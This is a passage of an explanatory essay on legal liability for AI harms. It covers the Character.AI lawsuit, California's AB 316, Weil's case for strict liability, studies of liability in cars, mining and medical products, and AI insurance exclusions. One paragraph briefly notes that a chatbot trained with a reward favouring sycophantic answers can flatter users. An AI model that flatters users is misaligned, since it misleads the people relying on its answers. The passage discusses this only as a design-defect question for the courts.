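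In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot app, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued the company after her son's suicide. The judge allowed the claims so far as they concerned defects in the app's design, and distinguished these from claims about the ideas expressed in its messages. This early ruling decided only that the case could continue, not that the app was defective or had caused the death. The parties later agreed to settle, and other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

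Using a reward that makes sycophantic answers more likely is a design choice, although a single flattering answer looks like content. A plaintiff who can show what the company rewarded therefore has a stronger argument that the design was at fault.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or shares the blame with someone else, so the law doesn't make AI companies strictly liable.

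### The case for strict liability for advanced AI

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that the law should treat the development and use of some advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, as it does blasting with explosives. Under this rule, known as strict liability, a developer would pay for the resulting harm even if it had followed good practice. One reason is that nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe, so a developer could meet every accepted standard and still impose a large risk on the public. Developers also know more than courts do about which safeguards would help, and strict liability gives them a reason to use that knowledge.

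Weil also wants courts to award extra damages for accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose one kind of failure usually does $10 million of harm, but about one time in 1,000 it causes a $100 billion catastrophe. No developer could pay for the catastrophe. If courts added $100 million to the award in each ordinary case, the developer would face the full expected cost while it could still pay. But a court would have to estimate how often such failures become catastrophes. If the rate were one in 10,000, the right addition would be only $10 million.

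Full strict liability can delay useful products, because a company that pays for all the harm still doesn't count what users lose by waiting. This supports making the company pay for less than 100% of the harm in cases like the earlier example with only 25 defects to remove, though 10% could be far too little in other cases.

Small developers may be unable to afford insurance or even one large claim, which could leave the market to a few big companies. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds that software into a commercial product, the manufacturer is liable for its defects. A larger manufacturer can also agree not to recover compensation from a small software firm. Victims can still claim compensation in both cases. But if somebody downloads a free, non-commercial model and it injures them, the directive doesn't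 give them anyone to sue.

Awards can also be hard to predict, particularly for psychological harm and when courts add punitive damages. A 1% chance of a $100 million award has the same expected cost as a certain payment of $1 million, but it could bankrupt a small company. A fixed schedule of payments would be more predictable, but it would pay some victims too much and others too little. Companies also face uncertainty under a negligence rule, because they have to guess what a court will later consider reasonable.

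### What happened in other industries

Research on other industries shows that liability can change safety, but not always in the same direction. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied American states between 1970 and 1998, some of which had adopted "no-fault" laws that limit drivers' liability to one another. They found that these reductions in liability led to more traffic deaths.

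Fishback (1987) found in *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace* that fatal coal mining accidents rose when American states moved from negligence towards making employers pay for accidents regardless of fault. Miners worked largely unsupervised, so employers couldn't easily make them more careful, and better compensation may have weakened the miners' own reasons to avoid risk. An AI company has a similar problem if it can't see how customers use its model. But it has more control over the design than mine employers had, and it can log use and restrict dangerous requests.

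Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, found that several American laws that limited damages were associated with fewer non-traffic accidental deaths. They argue that lower liability costs made safety-improving products and services, such as medicines and emergency care, cheaper and easier to get. This is the strongest evidence here for the objection that liability can suppress useful products, but states that limited damages may have differed from others in ways the study didn't account for.

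Whether liability encourages or discourages innovation seems to depend on how large it is. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Moore found that higher liability costs were associated with more research spending by manufacturers when the costs were low or moderate, but with less when they were very high. Liability can also reduce innovation by discouraging suppliers. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Galasso and Luo found that innovation in medical implants fell after lawsuits made suppliers of the materials wary of the market. A supplier of a general AI model might likewise stop selling to hospitals if those sales brought in little of its revenue but most of its legal risk. Neither study covers software, which producers can repair cheaply after sale, so they can't show how large the effects would be for AI.

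### Insurance

Insurance ensures that victims can collect, but it can also weaken the incentive that liability creates. Suppose an insurer covers the $4,500 of harm per defect that the company in the delay example doesn't already bear. The month's delay would save the insurer $360,000 in claims. If the premium is the same whether or not the company delays, the company loses $60,000 by waiting, just as it did before it was liable. A premium discount of more than $60,000 for the extra testing would change its decision, and the insurer could afford several times that.

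The insurer can offer that discount only if it can check the testing and estimate how much harm the testing prevents. Many insurers have little past data on AI, and one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. Such requests don't show how many customers have lost cover.

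A large company without liability insurance has more reason to prevent defects, because it pays for them itself, but a small one may go bankrupt and leave its victims uncompensated. According to A&O Shearman, Germany's parliament has made a non-binding request that the government consider compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers, and a privately funded compensation scheme. If a government makes insurance compulsory for AI developers, those that insurers refuse to cover will be unable to release models legally.
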